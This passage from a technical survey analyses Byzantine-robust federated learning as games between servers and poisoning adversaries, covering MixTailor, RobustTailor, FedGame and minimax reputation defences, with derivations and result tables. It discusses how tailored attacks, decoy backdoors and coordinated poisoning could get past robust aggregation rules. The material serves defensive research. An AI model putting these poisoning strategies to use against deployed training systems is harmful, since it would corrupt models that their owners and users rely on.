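If λL is twice β, for example, M/q must exceed 3, so the condition holds only if the attack defeats fewer than a third of the rules. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that every defeated rule fails as badly as possible.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues used a pool of 64 rules from four families: the median, Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan. Bulyan selects updates with a rule such as Krum, then combines them with a variant of the trimmed mean. Each family has 16 versions, which measure distance with different ℓp norms. Setting p = 2 gives ordinary distance, and larger values of p give more weight to the largest difference in any single coordinate.

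The 64 rules may protect the server no better than four. An attack that defeats all 16 versions of Krum gives M/q = 64/16 = 4, the same ratio as in a pool with one version of each family. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues similarly argue that randomising a setting, such as which updates a rule samples, gives less protection than randomising the structure of the rule, because the adversary can attack the structure that all the versions share. They also removed whole families from the pool and found that the results stayed roughly the same, so no single family was responsible for them.

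They also argue that a larger pool makes the adversary's computation harder, since it has to design an attack against every rule, and they know of no efficient method that provably defeats several at once. But the adversary doesn't need to defeat them all. In the example with λL = 2β, the guarantee lapses once a third of the pool fails, and rules that share a weakness may fail together without any extra computation.

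### What the convergence theorem covers

A good direction in one round does not show that training ends well. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove that, under a generalised Krum that can use any ℓp norm, the gradient goes to zero with probability 1. The theorem requires n > 2f + 2, a smooth loss, and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It covers a single rule used throughout training, so the case for a mixed pool also depends on the condition on M/q.

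The proof builds on a bound for the error in Krum's expected output. When clients have similar data, the squared distance from the true gradient is at most

2σ² · (1 + d^c · (1 + 2f/(n − 2f − 2))), where c = |p − 2|/p

Here σ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest update and the true gradient, and d is the number of weights in the model. With twelve clients, two of them compromised, the bound for Euclidean distance is about 5.3σ². For p = 16 and a million weights, it is about 590,000σ², which guarantees almost nothing. Versions of Krum that use norms with large p may still work well, but this theorem gives little reason to expect it.

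The conclusion that the gradient reaches zero also looks too strong when honest clients need different models. Suppose ten clients train a single weight w, each with loss (w − a)²/2. Four honest clients have a = 0, three have a = 1, and the three compromised clients pretend to have a = 0. Krum always returns the gradient of a client with a = 0, so training ends at w = 0, where the honest clients' average gradient is −3/7.

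Most of the theorem's conditions restrict how the loss behaves far from the origin, but this failure happens near the solution. It is safer to conclude only that Krum moves the model in the right direction until the gradient is about as small as the differences between honest clients. That agrees with the older theorem by Blanchard and colleagues and with the limits that heterogeneity imposes on every aggregation rule.

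### The tests of MixTailor

The twelve-client experiments compared MixTailor with an "omniscient" server that averaged the ten honest gradients. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues say in their summary that MixTailor came within 2% of this server's accuracy on MNIST. In their results section, they report a difference within 1% for both the attack with ε = 0.1 and the one with ε = 10.

They varied the setting in several ways:

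| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Krum failed, MixTailor did not |
| MNIST, one digit per honest client, ε = 0.1 | MixTailor stayed robust when the server first applied a form of bucketing |
| MNIST, four compromised clients, ε = 10 | The geometric median was vulnerable, and MixTailor did better than the worst rule |
| CIFAR-10, small and large ε | MixTailor did better than the worst rule in each case |

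The test with four compromised clients had to drop Bulyan from the pool, because Bulyan needs more than 4f + 3 clients, where f is the number compromised. Here 4f + 3 is 19, and there were only twelve clients.

They also tried an adaptive adversary that tests a list of ε values in every round and uses the most harmful one. The adversary can run a fixed rule itself to see what each ε does, but against MixTailor it picks a rule from the pool at random and tailors ε to that rule. MixTailor withstood this attack too.

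A stronger adversary would look for the ε that does the most harm on average over the whole pool. In the solved damage table, if the server uses rules 1 and 2 equally often, attack A does 0.6 damage on average. An adversary that guesses a rule and tailors its attack to the guess uses A and B half the time each, and does only 0.525. The adaptive test therefore probably understates the damage an informed adversary can do to MixTailor.

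None of these tests involves a backdoor, which MixTailor is not designed to stop.

### How much probability the resisting rules need

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, extend the condition on the pool to draws with unequal probabilities. Take an attack that defeats some of the rules. Let S be the size of the worst negative inner product between a defeated rule's output and the honest average, and let I be the smallest inner product among the rules that resist. The random draw still points the right way on average if the total probability of the resisting rules exceeds

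S/(S + I)

Suppose the honest average is 1.0, the defeated rules return −0.2 and the resisting ones return 0.8. The threshold is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. If the defeated rules return −5 instead, the threshold rises to 5/5.8, about 86%. A rule that fails badly should therefore have a small chance of being drawn, or a limit on the length of its output.

If each rule is equally likely to be drawn, the resisting rules have total probability (M − q)/M. Substituting this into the condition gives M/q > 1 + S/I, which has the same form as MixTailor's condition.

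The probabilities have to satisfy the condition for every attack at once. Suppose attack A defeats only rule 1, attack B defeats only rule 2, and both have a threshold of 60%. With only these two rules, each would need a probability above 60%, which is impossible. Adding a third rule that resists both attacks makes the condition satisfiable. If the three rules have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, the resisting rules have a total probability of 70% under either attack.

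In Zhao and colleagues' convergence theorem, the bound on the average squared gradient shrinks towards 15 · κ_avg · G² as training goes on. Here κ_avg is the average κ of the rules under the server's probabilities, and G limits the differences between honest clients' gradients. The bound therefore still allows some error when honest clients differ. If two rules with κ of 0.2 and 1.0 each have probability 1/2, the limit is 9G².

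### Hiding the pool

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the server draw from a hidden pool of rules. They call a server black-box if clients can't find out which rules it uses and white-box if they can. A black-box server with one fixed rule isn't safe for long, because the adversary can try different attacks and see which works.

In the experiments, the server sampled 20% of 200 clients in each round, and between 2.5% and 10% of all clients were malicious. The models learned to recognise handwritten characters and CIFAR-10 photographs. The pool of aggregation rules contained Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. When the pool was public, the adversary had one attack tailored to each rule and used whichever did the most harm across the pool, which is a harder test of choosing rules at random than an adversary that guesses a rule.

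The server lost less accuracy when it drew its aggregation rule with equal probability from a pool hidden from the adversary than when it used a known fixed rule or drew at random from a known pool. This also held with 500 and 1,000 clients and with different degrees of heterogeneity. Under simpler attacks, such as random noise and flipped labels, fixed rules and random draws did about equally well.

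How much the server gains by keeping its probabilities secret depends on what they are. If it chooses between the aggregation rules in the damage table with equal probability, an adversary that knows this causes expected damage of 0.6, while one that picks its attack by tossing a coin causes 0.525. Under the equilibrium mix, both adversaries cause the same expected damage.

In another version by Zhao and colleagues, the server has a small clean dataset. It runs every rule, compares each result with an update computed from its own data, and gives the closer results a higher chance of being chosen. This did better than choosing every rule with equal probability. But the probabilities depend on the clients' updates, so the adversary can influence them. A tailored attack would try to make the damaged results resemble the server's update.

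### From MixTailor to RobustTailor

The server in MixTailor doesn't know its payoffs because it can't tell which updates are honest. It can calculate the payoffs in a simulation, where it creates the honest updates itself.

Xie and colleagues describe RobustTailor as a simulation-based framework that prevents the adversary from being omniscient, and they derive convergence guarantees for it. They report that it improves robustness significantly and, under challenging attacks, performs close to an upper bound that assumes perfect knowledge of the honest clients.

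In one version of their abstract, they mention "a minor trade-off of privacy", while in the journal version they say the privacy guarantees are almost the same as those of standard robust aggregation. Standard robust aggregation already gives up some privacy, because rules like Krum have to compare individual updates. Under plain averaging, cryptographic methods can let the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any of them separately.

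### How to simulate the game

A server can build and solve a simulated game in the following generic way, though RobustTailor's algorithm may differ in its details. The server starts with a small dataset that resembles the clients' data. It splits the data among n − f imaginary honest clients and computes an update for each. It then uses an attack from a list to create f false updates, and combines all n updates with one of its aggregation rules. It measures the damage as the distance between the result and the average of the imaginary honest updates. The server repeats this for every pair of rule and attack and records the damage in a table.

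The server can now let two imaginary players, a defender and an attacker, play the game over and over with a standard algorithm called Hedge. Each player gives all its moves equal weight at first. After every simulated round, the defender multiplies the weight of each rule by

exp(−s × the damage that rule would have suffered)

and the attacker multiplies the weight of each attack by exp(+s × the damage that attack would have done). The small number s sets how quickly they adapt. Each player's probabilities are its weights divided by their sum.

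In the solved table, both players start at 50:50. The expected damage is 0.55 under rule 1 and 0.5 under rule 2, so the defender shifts slightly towards rule 2. With s = 0.5, the probability of rule 1 falls to 0.494. Attack A has an expected damage of 0.6 and attack B 0.45, so the probability of A rises to 0.519. As A becomes more common, the defender moves further away from rule 1, until B becomes the better attack and the attacker starts shifting towards it.

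The two players' strategies tend to cycle around the equilibrium instead of converging to it, so the server averages the defender's probabilities over all the simulated rounds. It then draws an aggregation rule with these average probabilities and applies it to the real updates. The draw doesn't depend on those updates, so the adversary still can't influence which rule is chosen.

### Why low regret gives an approximate equilibrium

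A player's regret is how much worse it did than if it had always played the single move that was best in hindsight. Over a simulation of T rounds, D is the average damage, p̄ is the defender's average strategy and q̄ is the attacker's.

If the defender had used one rule m throughout, its average damage would have been the damage that m suffers against q̄. Its average regret is therefore

R_def = D − (lowest damage any rule suffers against q̄)

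By the same reasoning, the attacker's average regret is

R_att = (highest damage any attack does against p̄) − D

Adding the two equations removes D:

R_def + R_att = (highest damage against p̄) − (lowest damage against q̄)

The value of the game lies between the most damage any attack does against the defender's average strategy p̄ and the least damage any rule suffers against the attacker's average strategy q̄, because the defender can't guarantee less than the value and the attacker can't guarantee more. These two amounts differ by at most the sum of the two players' regrets, so the worst-case damage under p̄ exceeds the value by at most that sum. Neither player could gain more than this by switching strategy alone, so p̄ and q̄ form an approximate equilibrium.

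Hedge keeps regret low. Suppose the defender has N rules, each with a starting weight of 1, and all damages lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds, the weight of the best rule is exp(−s × its total damage), and the sum of all the weights is at least this large. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that in each round the sum shrinks to at most exp(−s × the defender's expected damage + s²/8) times its previous size. Combining the two facts and taking logarithms gives

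total regret ≤ (ln N)/s + T·s/8

The bound is smallest at s = √(8 ln N/T). Dividing it by T then gives

average regret ≤ √(ln N/(2T))

The same bound holds for the attacker. With four moves and 1,000 rounds, each player's average regret is at most √(1.386/2000), or 0.026, so the gap is at most about 0.05. The next table gives the bound on the gap for other cases.

| Simulated rounds | 4 rules, 4 attacks | 64 rules, 4 attacks |
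|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.227 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

A hundred times as many rounds make the gap ten times smaller. Extra rules add little, because only the logarithm of their number matters.

If the table is small and complete, linear programming solves it exactly, and the server doesn't need Hedge. Repeated play is more useful when the attacker can search for new attacks during the game, or when the server creates new imaginary updates in every simulated round.

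### When the simulated damages are wrong

Suppose every entry in the simulated table is within e of the true damage, and let v_sim be the value of the simulated game. The server's best mix for the simulated table limits the simulated damage to v_sim, so the true damage under this mix is at most v_sim + e.

The simulated value can't be much too high either. The best mix for the true table limits the true damage to v, so it limits the simulated damage to v + e. The server's mix is at least as good in the simulation, which means that v_sim ≤ v + e. Putting the two steps together,

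true damage ≤ v_sim + e ≤ v + 2e

If the server solves the table with Hedge, the gap from the last derivation comes on top.

In the two-by-two table, the best fixed rule limits damage to 0.7, and the equilibrium mix limits it to 0.518. Approximating that mix with a thousand rounds of Hedge, with two moves per side, adds at most 0.037 to the damage. The simulated mix is therefore guaranteed to do better than the best fixed rule if e is below about 0.07.

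The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose the simulation gives 0.8 and 0.3 for rule 1 and 0.4 and 0.6 for rule 2, and each number is wrong by 0.1. The server would use rule 1 with probability 2/7 instead of 4/11, and its true worst case would be 0.557, compared with a bound of 0.718.

Unrepresentative data can cause much larger errors. In the five-client example, the honest updates range from 0.8 to 1.5, and a false update of 0.75 causes damage of 0.30 under Krum. Suppose the server's data is more uniform and produces imaginary honest updates of 1.05, 1.08, 1.12 and 1.15, which have the same average, 1.1. A false update just below the lowest honest one, as before, might be 1.04. Krum then returns 1.05, and the simulated damage is only 0.05.

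The server would underestimate the damage this attack does under Krum by a factor of six. Simulating more rounds wouldn't correct this, because it reduces the gap from Hedge but leaves e unchanged. An adversary that knew the server's data could repeat the simulation to look for attacks whose damage the simulation underestimates. Real client data would make the simulation more accurate, but clients who supplied it would lose some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

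### Attacks missing from the simulation

The guarantee can cover a real attack that isn't on the server's list. It holds if some mixture of the simulated attacks does at least as much damage against every rule. If the real attack does more damage than that mixture against some rules, but never by more than h, then its damage under the server's mix of rules exceeds the guaranteed limit by at most h.

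Attack C, for example, isn't covered. It does 0.6 damage to rule 1 and 0.8 to rule 2. The closest mixture, which uses A with probability 3/11 and B with probability 8/11, does 0.391 and 0.591, so C exceeds it by 0.209 against each rule. Adding 0.209 to the value of 0.518 gives 0.727, which is exactly the damage C does to the 4/11 mix.

A useful list therefore contains attacks that harm the rules in different ways, since many versions of one attack that differ only slightly in size may add very little. The server could also search for an attack that does well against its current mix, add it to the table, solve the game again and repeat. This approximates an informed adversary better, but the search may miss the worst attack because a small change in the attack can sharply change the damage under rules like Krum.

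Such a list can quickly go out of date. Newer aggregation rules, typically with added clipping or filtering, had shown promise against advanced attacks, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* that carefully designed attacks defeat these rules as well. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* looks for a defence that needs no prior knowledge of the attackers' strategies, which would remove the need for a list.

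### The cost of simulation

The simulated players need little computation. With four rules and four attacks, 1,000 rounds of Hedge take about 32,000 multiplications. Filling in the table takes far more computation, because the server has to create the imaginary honest updates and then run an aggregation rule 16 times, or 256 times with 64 rules and four attacks. For twelve clients, each run of Krum computes the distances between 66 pairs of updates, which takes 66 million subtractions for a model with a million weights. Designing each attack by optimisation adds further computation.

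A round with 1,000 clients has 499,500 pairs, so each run of Krum takes about 7,600 times as long as with twelve. The server could simulate fewer clients, but the table would be less accurate because damage depends on n and f. It could also reuse one table for many training rounds, although the honest updates change as the model improves. Li and colleagues think it is often infeasible to solve the game during training, and they too assume that the server has a small random sample of the clients' data.

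### Tests against newer attacks

The MixTailor experiments date from 2022, and their main attacks from 2020. Xie and colleagues cite tailored attacks from 2020 to 2023 as the reason for RobustTailor. No one appears to have published a test of RobustTailor against attacks from 2025 or 2026, so its reported closeness to the upper bound is evidence about older attacks.

Recent work has moved towards servers that learn how to aggregate. *FedStrategist* (2025) trains an agent to choose the aggregation rule as conditions change. One test used a "stealth" adversary designed to neutralise particular signals that help the agent recognise an attack. In another, a server with no robust rule reached high accuracy even though its model was compromised, and the agent learned to protect the model instead of pursuing higher accuracy. Parsa and colleagues learn a weight for each client's update during training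 instead of choosing among rules. They tested their method with 40% of the clients malicious.

These results don't show how an equilibrium mix would perform against current attacks. A fair test would give the adversary the pool, the server's data and the probabilities, and let it search for the update that does the most damage on average under that mix. It would also have to include attacks the server had not simulated.

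## Games over how strongly each compromised client is poisoned

In MixTailor and RobustTailor, the server chooses among aggregation rules and the adversary can send any vectors. In another family of games, both players have simpler moves. The adversary decides which of its clients to poison, or how much of each client's training data to poison, and the server decides which clients to admit or how much weight to give them. Each player picks a few numbers between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium sometimes has an explicit formula. But some of these games are so simple that it makes no difference whether one adversary controls all the compromised clients.

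### When coordination makes no difference

Let r_i be the poisoning ratio of client i, the share of its training data that the adversary poisons. Suppose that, for any given move by the server, the adversary's payoff is a sum with one term per compromised client:

J = h_1(r_1) + … + h_f(r_f)

The adversary maximizes J by maximizing each term separately, so it chooses the same r_i as an attacker who controls only client i and gains h_i. We call such a payoff separable.

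With two compromised clients, the test is whether poisoning the second adds the same damage regardless of what the first does. The median fails this test in the seven-client example, where the first attacking client adds no damage and the second adds 0.1.

Similar questions arise in security games, where an attacker picks targets and a defender guards them. Wang, Liu and Shroff (2016), in *Non-additive Security Games*, say it is common to assume that targets are independent, so that the payoff from a group is the sum of the separate payoffs. *Additive Security Games* (2022) states that, under this assumption, the expected outcome at equilibrium depends only on how likely each target is to be attacked and defended. The attacker then gains nothing by tossing one coin for all targets, although doing so did help against the median.

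A limited budget can make coordination across clients matter even when the payoff is separable. If an adversary can poison only 100 training examples in total, every example it uses on one client leaves fewer for the others. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) makes this point about attackers and defenders with limited resources.

### FedGame

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, model backdoor attacks as a minimax game. The server has a small clean dataset but doesn't know which clients are compromised, what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker wants. It scores the clients in three steps:

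1. It adds the plain average of all updates to the current model. If there is an attack, this auxiliary model probably contains the backdoor.
2. It searches the auxiliary model for a trigger and the class that the trigger produces.
3. It puts the recovered trigger on its clean images and counts how often each client's own model gives that class.

A client's genuine score p_i is 1 minus this frequency, and the server weights each update by its score. Suppose six compromised clients' models respond to the trigger 95% of the time and four honest clients' models give the same class 10% of the time. The scores are 0.05 and 0.9, so the compromised clients' share of the total weight falls from 60% to 0.3/3.9, about 8%.

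The attacker chooses the trigger and each client's poisoning ratio to maximise

(sum of compromised clients' scores) − (sum of honest clients' scores) + λ · (sum of r_i)

where λ sets how much it values poisoning. The server chooses the recovered trigger and class to minimise the same quantity.

Jia and colleagues call this a zero-sum Stackelberg game, but they don't compute an equilibrium. The server can't evaluate the payoff because it doesn't know which clients are compromised, so it relies on the three steps above. The attacker doesn't know the honest clients' scores or the trigger the server will recover, so it estimates p_i with its own trigger. For each client, it tries ratios in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one with the highest p_i + λr_i.

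This search is separable, so independent attackers would choose the same ratios as a single adversary. But coordination could help in the real system, because the server's first step combines all the updates. For example, an adversary could make some of its clients plant a conspicuous decoy backdoor. If the server recovered the decoy's trigger, it would give those clients low scores while others carried the real backdoor. Jia and colleagues tested several adaptive attacks, including optimised triggers, but not this one.

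Adding the score and the poisoning ratio also makes the payoff a poor measure of damage. With λ = 1, a fully poisoned client with a score of 0 and an unpoisoned client with a score of 1 each add 1 to the payoff. The server ignores the first and the second has no backdoor, so neither does any harm. An attacker using a better measure of damage might have done more harm in the experiments.

The experiments used ten clients, six of them compromised. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 when the clients had similar data. The scaling attack enlarges the false updates, and the distributed attack splits the trigger among the compromised clients.

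| Defence | Success of scaling attack | Success of distributed attack | Accuracy under scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.8% | 93.4% | 80.5% |
| Krum | 99.9% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Median | 99.8% | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| FLTrust | 99.5% | 66.6% | 75.7% |
| FedGame | 8.9% | 8.8% | 74.8% |

Without an attack, the plain average reached 81.1% accuracy, and 8.4% of triggered images were classified as the target class by chance. FedGame therefore removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect but lost about six percentage points of accuracy. Krum and the median have no guarantee when most clients are compromised, so FLTrust, which also uses clean data, is the fairer comparison. FedGame did about as well when its clean images were traffic signs, which have little in common with CIFAR-10.

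### What the closeness theorem covers

Jia and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the attacked model can end up from the model that FedGame would have trained without an attack. Let r be the sum of the compromised clients' poisoning ratios, M the greatest possible length of a gradient and η the learning rate. Let s be M times the sum of each compromised client's share of the weight multiplied by its poisoning ratio. After many rounds, the distance is at most

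[√(2ηs(1 + ηK + 2ηs)) + 2ηrM] / [1 − √(1 − ημ + 2ηs + η²K² + 2η²Ks)]

Here K limits how fast the gradients can change, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The theorem requires μ to be greater than 2s and the learning rate to be small enough. Without poisoning, r, s and the bound are all zero.

The bound is loose even for weak attacks. If μ = K = M = 1, η = 0.5, and six of ten equally weighted clients each poison 1% of their data, the bound is about 1.2. The theorem's assumptions already imply that no two models can be more than 2M/μ = 2 apart.

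A more serious problem comes from the assumption that the attack changes each client's share of the weight by at most a fraction r. If the defence reduces a compromised client's weight to zero, that is a change of 100%, so r must be at least 1. The bound is then at least 2M/μ, which is no better than what the other assumptions already imply. The theorem is therefore uninformative when the server succeeds in excluding the compromised clients. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so the evidence for FedGame comes from the experiments.

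### A formula for the poisoning ratio

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* multiplies each client's poisoning ratio by its weight instead of adding a score. Client i's weight is

w_i = (R_i + t − L·r_i) / (the sum of this expression over all clients)

R_i is the client's reputation, based on its past behaviour, and t is a constant threshold term. The server chooses the sensitivity L, which sets how sharply poisoning lowers a client's weight. In practice, the server uses projection pursuit analysis, which looks for a direction in which a few updates stand out from the rest. The formula assumes that how suspicious an update looks is proportional to r_i.

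The adversary's payoff, the sum of w_i·r_i over the compromised clients, is not separable, because every client's ratio appears in the shared denominator. To solve the game, the paper replaces the denominator with a constant C, the sum of R_j + t over all clients. Client i then contributes

[(R_i + t)·r_i − L·r_i²]/C

The slope of this expression is (R_i + t − 2L·r_i)/C. Setting it to zero gives the adversary's best ratio:

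r_i* = (R_i + t)/(2L)

If the formula gives more than 1, the best ratio is 1. With R_i + t = 1.2, r_i* is 0.6 at L = 1 and 0.3 at L = 2. In both cases L·r_i* is 0.6, so the client gives up half its score (the numerator) in return for a stronger backdoor.

### Why the server chooses the highest sensitivity

Substituting r_i* into the payoff gives (R_i + t)²/(4LC) for each compromised client. Doubling L halves this amount, so the server chooses the highest L allowed. Raising L has no downside for the server because honest clients never look suspicious in this model.

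An honest hospital with unusual patients might send an update that resembles one with a poisoning ratio of 0.5. With R_i + t = 1.2, the hospital's score would be 0.7 at L = 1 but only 0.2 at L = 2. A compromised client can keep a score of 0.6 by reducing its poisoning as L rises, so at L = 2 the server would give it three times as much weight as the hospital.

We can check whether including this harm changes the server's choice. Suppose there are ten clients, three of them compromised, all with R_i + t = 1.2, so that C = 12. The adversary's best payoff is 0.09/L. If harm to honest clients costs the server another 0.04L, its total loss is

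0.09/L + 0.04L

which is smallest at L = 1.5. The total is 0.12 there, compared with 0.13 at L = 1 and 0.15 at L = 3. The adversary's best ratio is then 0.4, and at that ratio the server can't gain by changing L, so this is an equilibrium of the modified game. The preference for the highest possible L thus comes from leaving out harm to honest clients. If that harm is small or the limit on L is low, the server may still choose the limit.

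The paper acknowledges that a high L can penalise honest clients and says the maximum must be tuned with this in mind. The server therefore makes its most important choice, the maximum L, outside the game. The experiments set this maximum to 1.0.

### The effect of shared weights

With the constant C, one adversary and several independent attackers choose the same ratios. With the exact weights, the clients' choices interact again because the weights must add up to 1. When a client poisons more, its own score falls and the weights of all the other clients rise. A single adversary benefits when its other clients gain weight this way, but an independent attacker ignores this effect.

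The next table uses the same ten clients with L = 1. Each independent attacker tries to maximise its own w_i·r_i. The last column gives the exact total payoff over the three compromised clients.

| How the attackers choose | Poisoning ratio | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with constant C | 0.600 | 0.1059 |
| Three independent attackers | 0.618 | 0.1063 |
| One adversary | 0.653 | 0.1067 |

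Coordination makes the attack stronger, but the payoff rises by less than 1%, so the approximation does little harm here.

The paper tested its defence on German and Belgian traffic signs. The server sampled 40 of 300 clients in each round, and up to 30% of the participants were malicious. The table gives attack success after 100 rounds. RDFL groups similar updates and clips them, while RoPE looks for unusual updates along the directions in which updates vary most.

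| Attack | Signs | Plain average | RDFL | RoPE | The minimax defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | German | 100% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 10.8% |
| One trigger | Belgian | 100% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 1.1% |
| Several triggers needed together | German | 100% | 75.6% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Several triggers needed together | Belgian | 100% | 31.9% | 23.8% | 1.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed between about 95% and 98%. The improvements are large, but it is unclear how much the game contributes to them, because the defence also tracks reputations and groups suspicious updates, and the paper has no test that removes only the game. The results may also vary from run to run. In a separate test on the German signs, attack success was 16% when the reputation weighted past behaviour and gradient variation 50:50, 33% at 40:60 and 22% at 60:40. The adversary adapted its poisoning ratios to L but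 didn't try to make strongly poisoned updates look normal. Doing so would break the link between r_i and suspicion.

### When the payoff is the model's loss

Even with fixed weights, attacks interact if damage is measured by the model's loss. In *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026), each compromised client can multiply its gradient by 1 − 2a, where a = 0 is honest behavior and a = 1 reverses the gradient.

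Suppose five equally weighted clients all have a true gradient of 1, the loss is x²/2, the model starts at x = 1 and the learning rate is 1. Without an attack, the loss falls to zero. If one client reverses its gradient, the combined update is 0.6 and the loss is 0.08. If two clients do, the update is 0.2 and the loss is 0.32, which is twice the sum of their separate effects. A client therefore has more reason to attack if it expects another to attack.

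In StratFL, the attacker also wants to avoid detection, so its payoff falls as the server gives the compromised clients less weight. Neither player sees the other's moves, so each estimates them from the losses of the models it can test, then adjusts its own choice in small steps. Twarakavi and Nadendla show in experiments that these estimates stabilize, but they don't prove that the players reach an equilibrium.

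The tests used ten clients over 50 rounds. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed above 99% with seven compromised clients but fell to 10% with nine. The server had 1,000 clean examples to test models on, which helps explain why accuracy stayed high even when most clients were compromised. All compromised clients used the same value of a in each round, so the tests don't compare coordinated attacks with independent ones.

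### Choosing which clients to poison

*Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2023) studies a game in which the attacker chooses which clients to poison by changing their training labels. The clients are radio sensors that learn to tell two kinds of signal apart. Either the server decides which clients take part in training, or each client decides for itself.

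With two clients, the attacker can poison neither, either one or both. Its payoff rises as accuracy falls, and drops by c_A for each client it poisons. The server's payoff rises with accuracy, and drops by c_D for each client it admits.

Let U(k, i) be the model's accuracy with i admitted clients, k of them poisoned. In the symmetric solution, the attacker poisons each client with probability p and the server admits each with probability q. The attacker is indifferent about poisoning one more client when

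q·[q·(p·(U(1,2) − U(2,2)) + (1 − p)·(U(0,2) − U(1,2))) + (1 − q)·(U(0,1) − U(1,1))] = c_A

The left side is the expected loss of accuracy from poisoning that client. Now let A_i be the expected accuracy with i admitted clients. The server is indifferent about admitting one more when

q·(A_2 − A_1) + (1 − q)·(A_1 − A_0) = c_D

Sagduyu and colleagues take the solution of these two equations as the Nash equilibrium. They report its values only in plots, so the accuracies below are illustrative.

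| Clients admitted | None poisoned | One poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | | |
| One | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Two | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If both costs are 0.125, the equations give p = q = 1/2, but this is not an equilibrium against a single attacker. The next table lists the attacker's options when the server admits each client with probability 1/2.

| Attacker's choice | Expected loss of accuracy | Cost | Net gain |
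|---|---|---|---|
| Poison neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison one | 0.100 | 0.125 | −0.025 |
| Poison both | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

An attacker that tosses a separate coin for each client poisons exactly one of them half the time, so its average gain is −0.0125. It would avoid this loss by tossing one coin for both. The two equations don't capture this improvement because they only cover changes to one client's probability at a time. They describe two independent attackers who each control one client and benefit from the whole loss of accuracy.

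In this example, a single attacker's equilibrium is to poison both clients with probability 3/8 and neither otherwise, while the server still admits each client with probability 1/2. (This assumes that the server makes its two decisions independently. If it could coordinate them, it would prefer to admit exactly one client.)

Coordination makes no difference to the attacker here if the first and second poisoned clients do equal damage when the server admits both:

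U(0,2) − U(1,2) = U(1,2) − U(2,2)

In the example, the first poisoned client reduces accuracy by 0.1 and the second reduces it by another 0.3. If accuracy with one poisoned client were 0.7 instead of 0.8, both reductions would be 0.2 and the attacker's payoff would pass the separability test.

For more than two clients, Sagduyu and colleagues simplify the moves further. The attacker chooses only how many clients to poison and the server only how many to admit, and chance determines which ones. If there are five clients, the attacker poisons two and the server admits two, then the server admits no poisoned client with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.1. In the reported equilibria, the server's payoff per client fell as the number of clients grew.

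Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, fix the number of poisoned vehicles in advance. The attacker only decides whether to attack, and the defender whether to check and relabel suspicious training data. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability 0.8 without the defence and 0.2 with it, attacking costs 0.5 and defending costs 0.15. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability

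0.15/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25

and the defender defends with probability

(0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

As in the inspection game, each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs, so attacks are more frequent when defending reduces the defender's payoff by more. All the poisoned vehicles act together by assumption, so this game can't show what the attacker gains from coordinating them.

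## Games over many training rounds in which the server commits first

A one-round game models each round as independent of earlier ones. In real training, honest clients start each round from the model produced in the previous round, including any damage the adversary did to it, so the timing of an attack matters too.

Suppose honest training halves a model's distance from its best weight every round, and the adversary can push the weight off by 1 in only one of ten rounds. If it attacks in round 1, honest training shrinks the error to about 0.002 by round 10. If it waits until round 10, the finished model is off by 1. But if people use the model during training, the early attack does more harm, because its errors over the ten rounds add up to about 2, compared with 1 for the late attack. In a one-round game, both attacks do the same damage.

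*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* and its 2024 successor by Li and colleagues treat the whole training run as one Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. The server commits to its defence first (Stackelberg) without knowing what type of attacker it faces (Bayesian), and the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future (Markov).

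### State, moves and rewards

The state is the current global model. In each round, the server picks an aggregation rule and a post-training defence, which cleans up the model, for example by removing suspicious neurons. The attacker picks the updates of all the compromised clients. These choices and the honest clients' updates determine the next model.

The server's total reward over H rounds is

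γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … + γ^H·r_H

where r_t is minus the loss of the cleaned-up model after round t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rounds slightly less weight. The attacker adds up its own rewards in the same way. Li and colleagues count every round because clients may leave early and take the current model with them. The next round starts from the model as it was before the clean-up, so the clean-up has no effect on later training.

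The server does not know the attacker's type, which specifies each compromised client's aim (ruining accuracy or planting a backdoor), its method of computing updates, and settings such as the backdoor's trigger. The server has a list of possible types and a probability for each, perhaps based on how often people have reported that type.

Some attackers follow a fixed procedure whatever the server does. Against such an attacker, the server faces an ordinary planning problem, a Markov decision process. An adaptive attacker learns the policy against the server's defence that maximizes its total reward over the whole run.

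### Groups of clients with different aims

When some compromised clients plant a backdoor and others try to ruin the model, the 2023 report puts both groups under a single "synthetic" attacker. In the 2024 version, this attacker minimises

(average backdoor loss in the first group) − (average ordinary loss in the second group)

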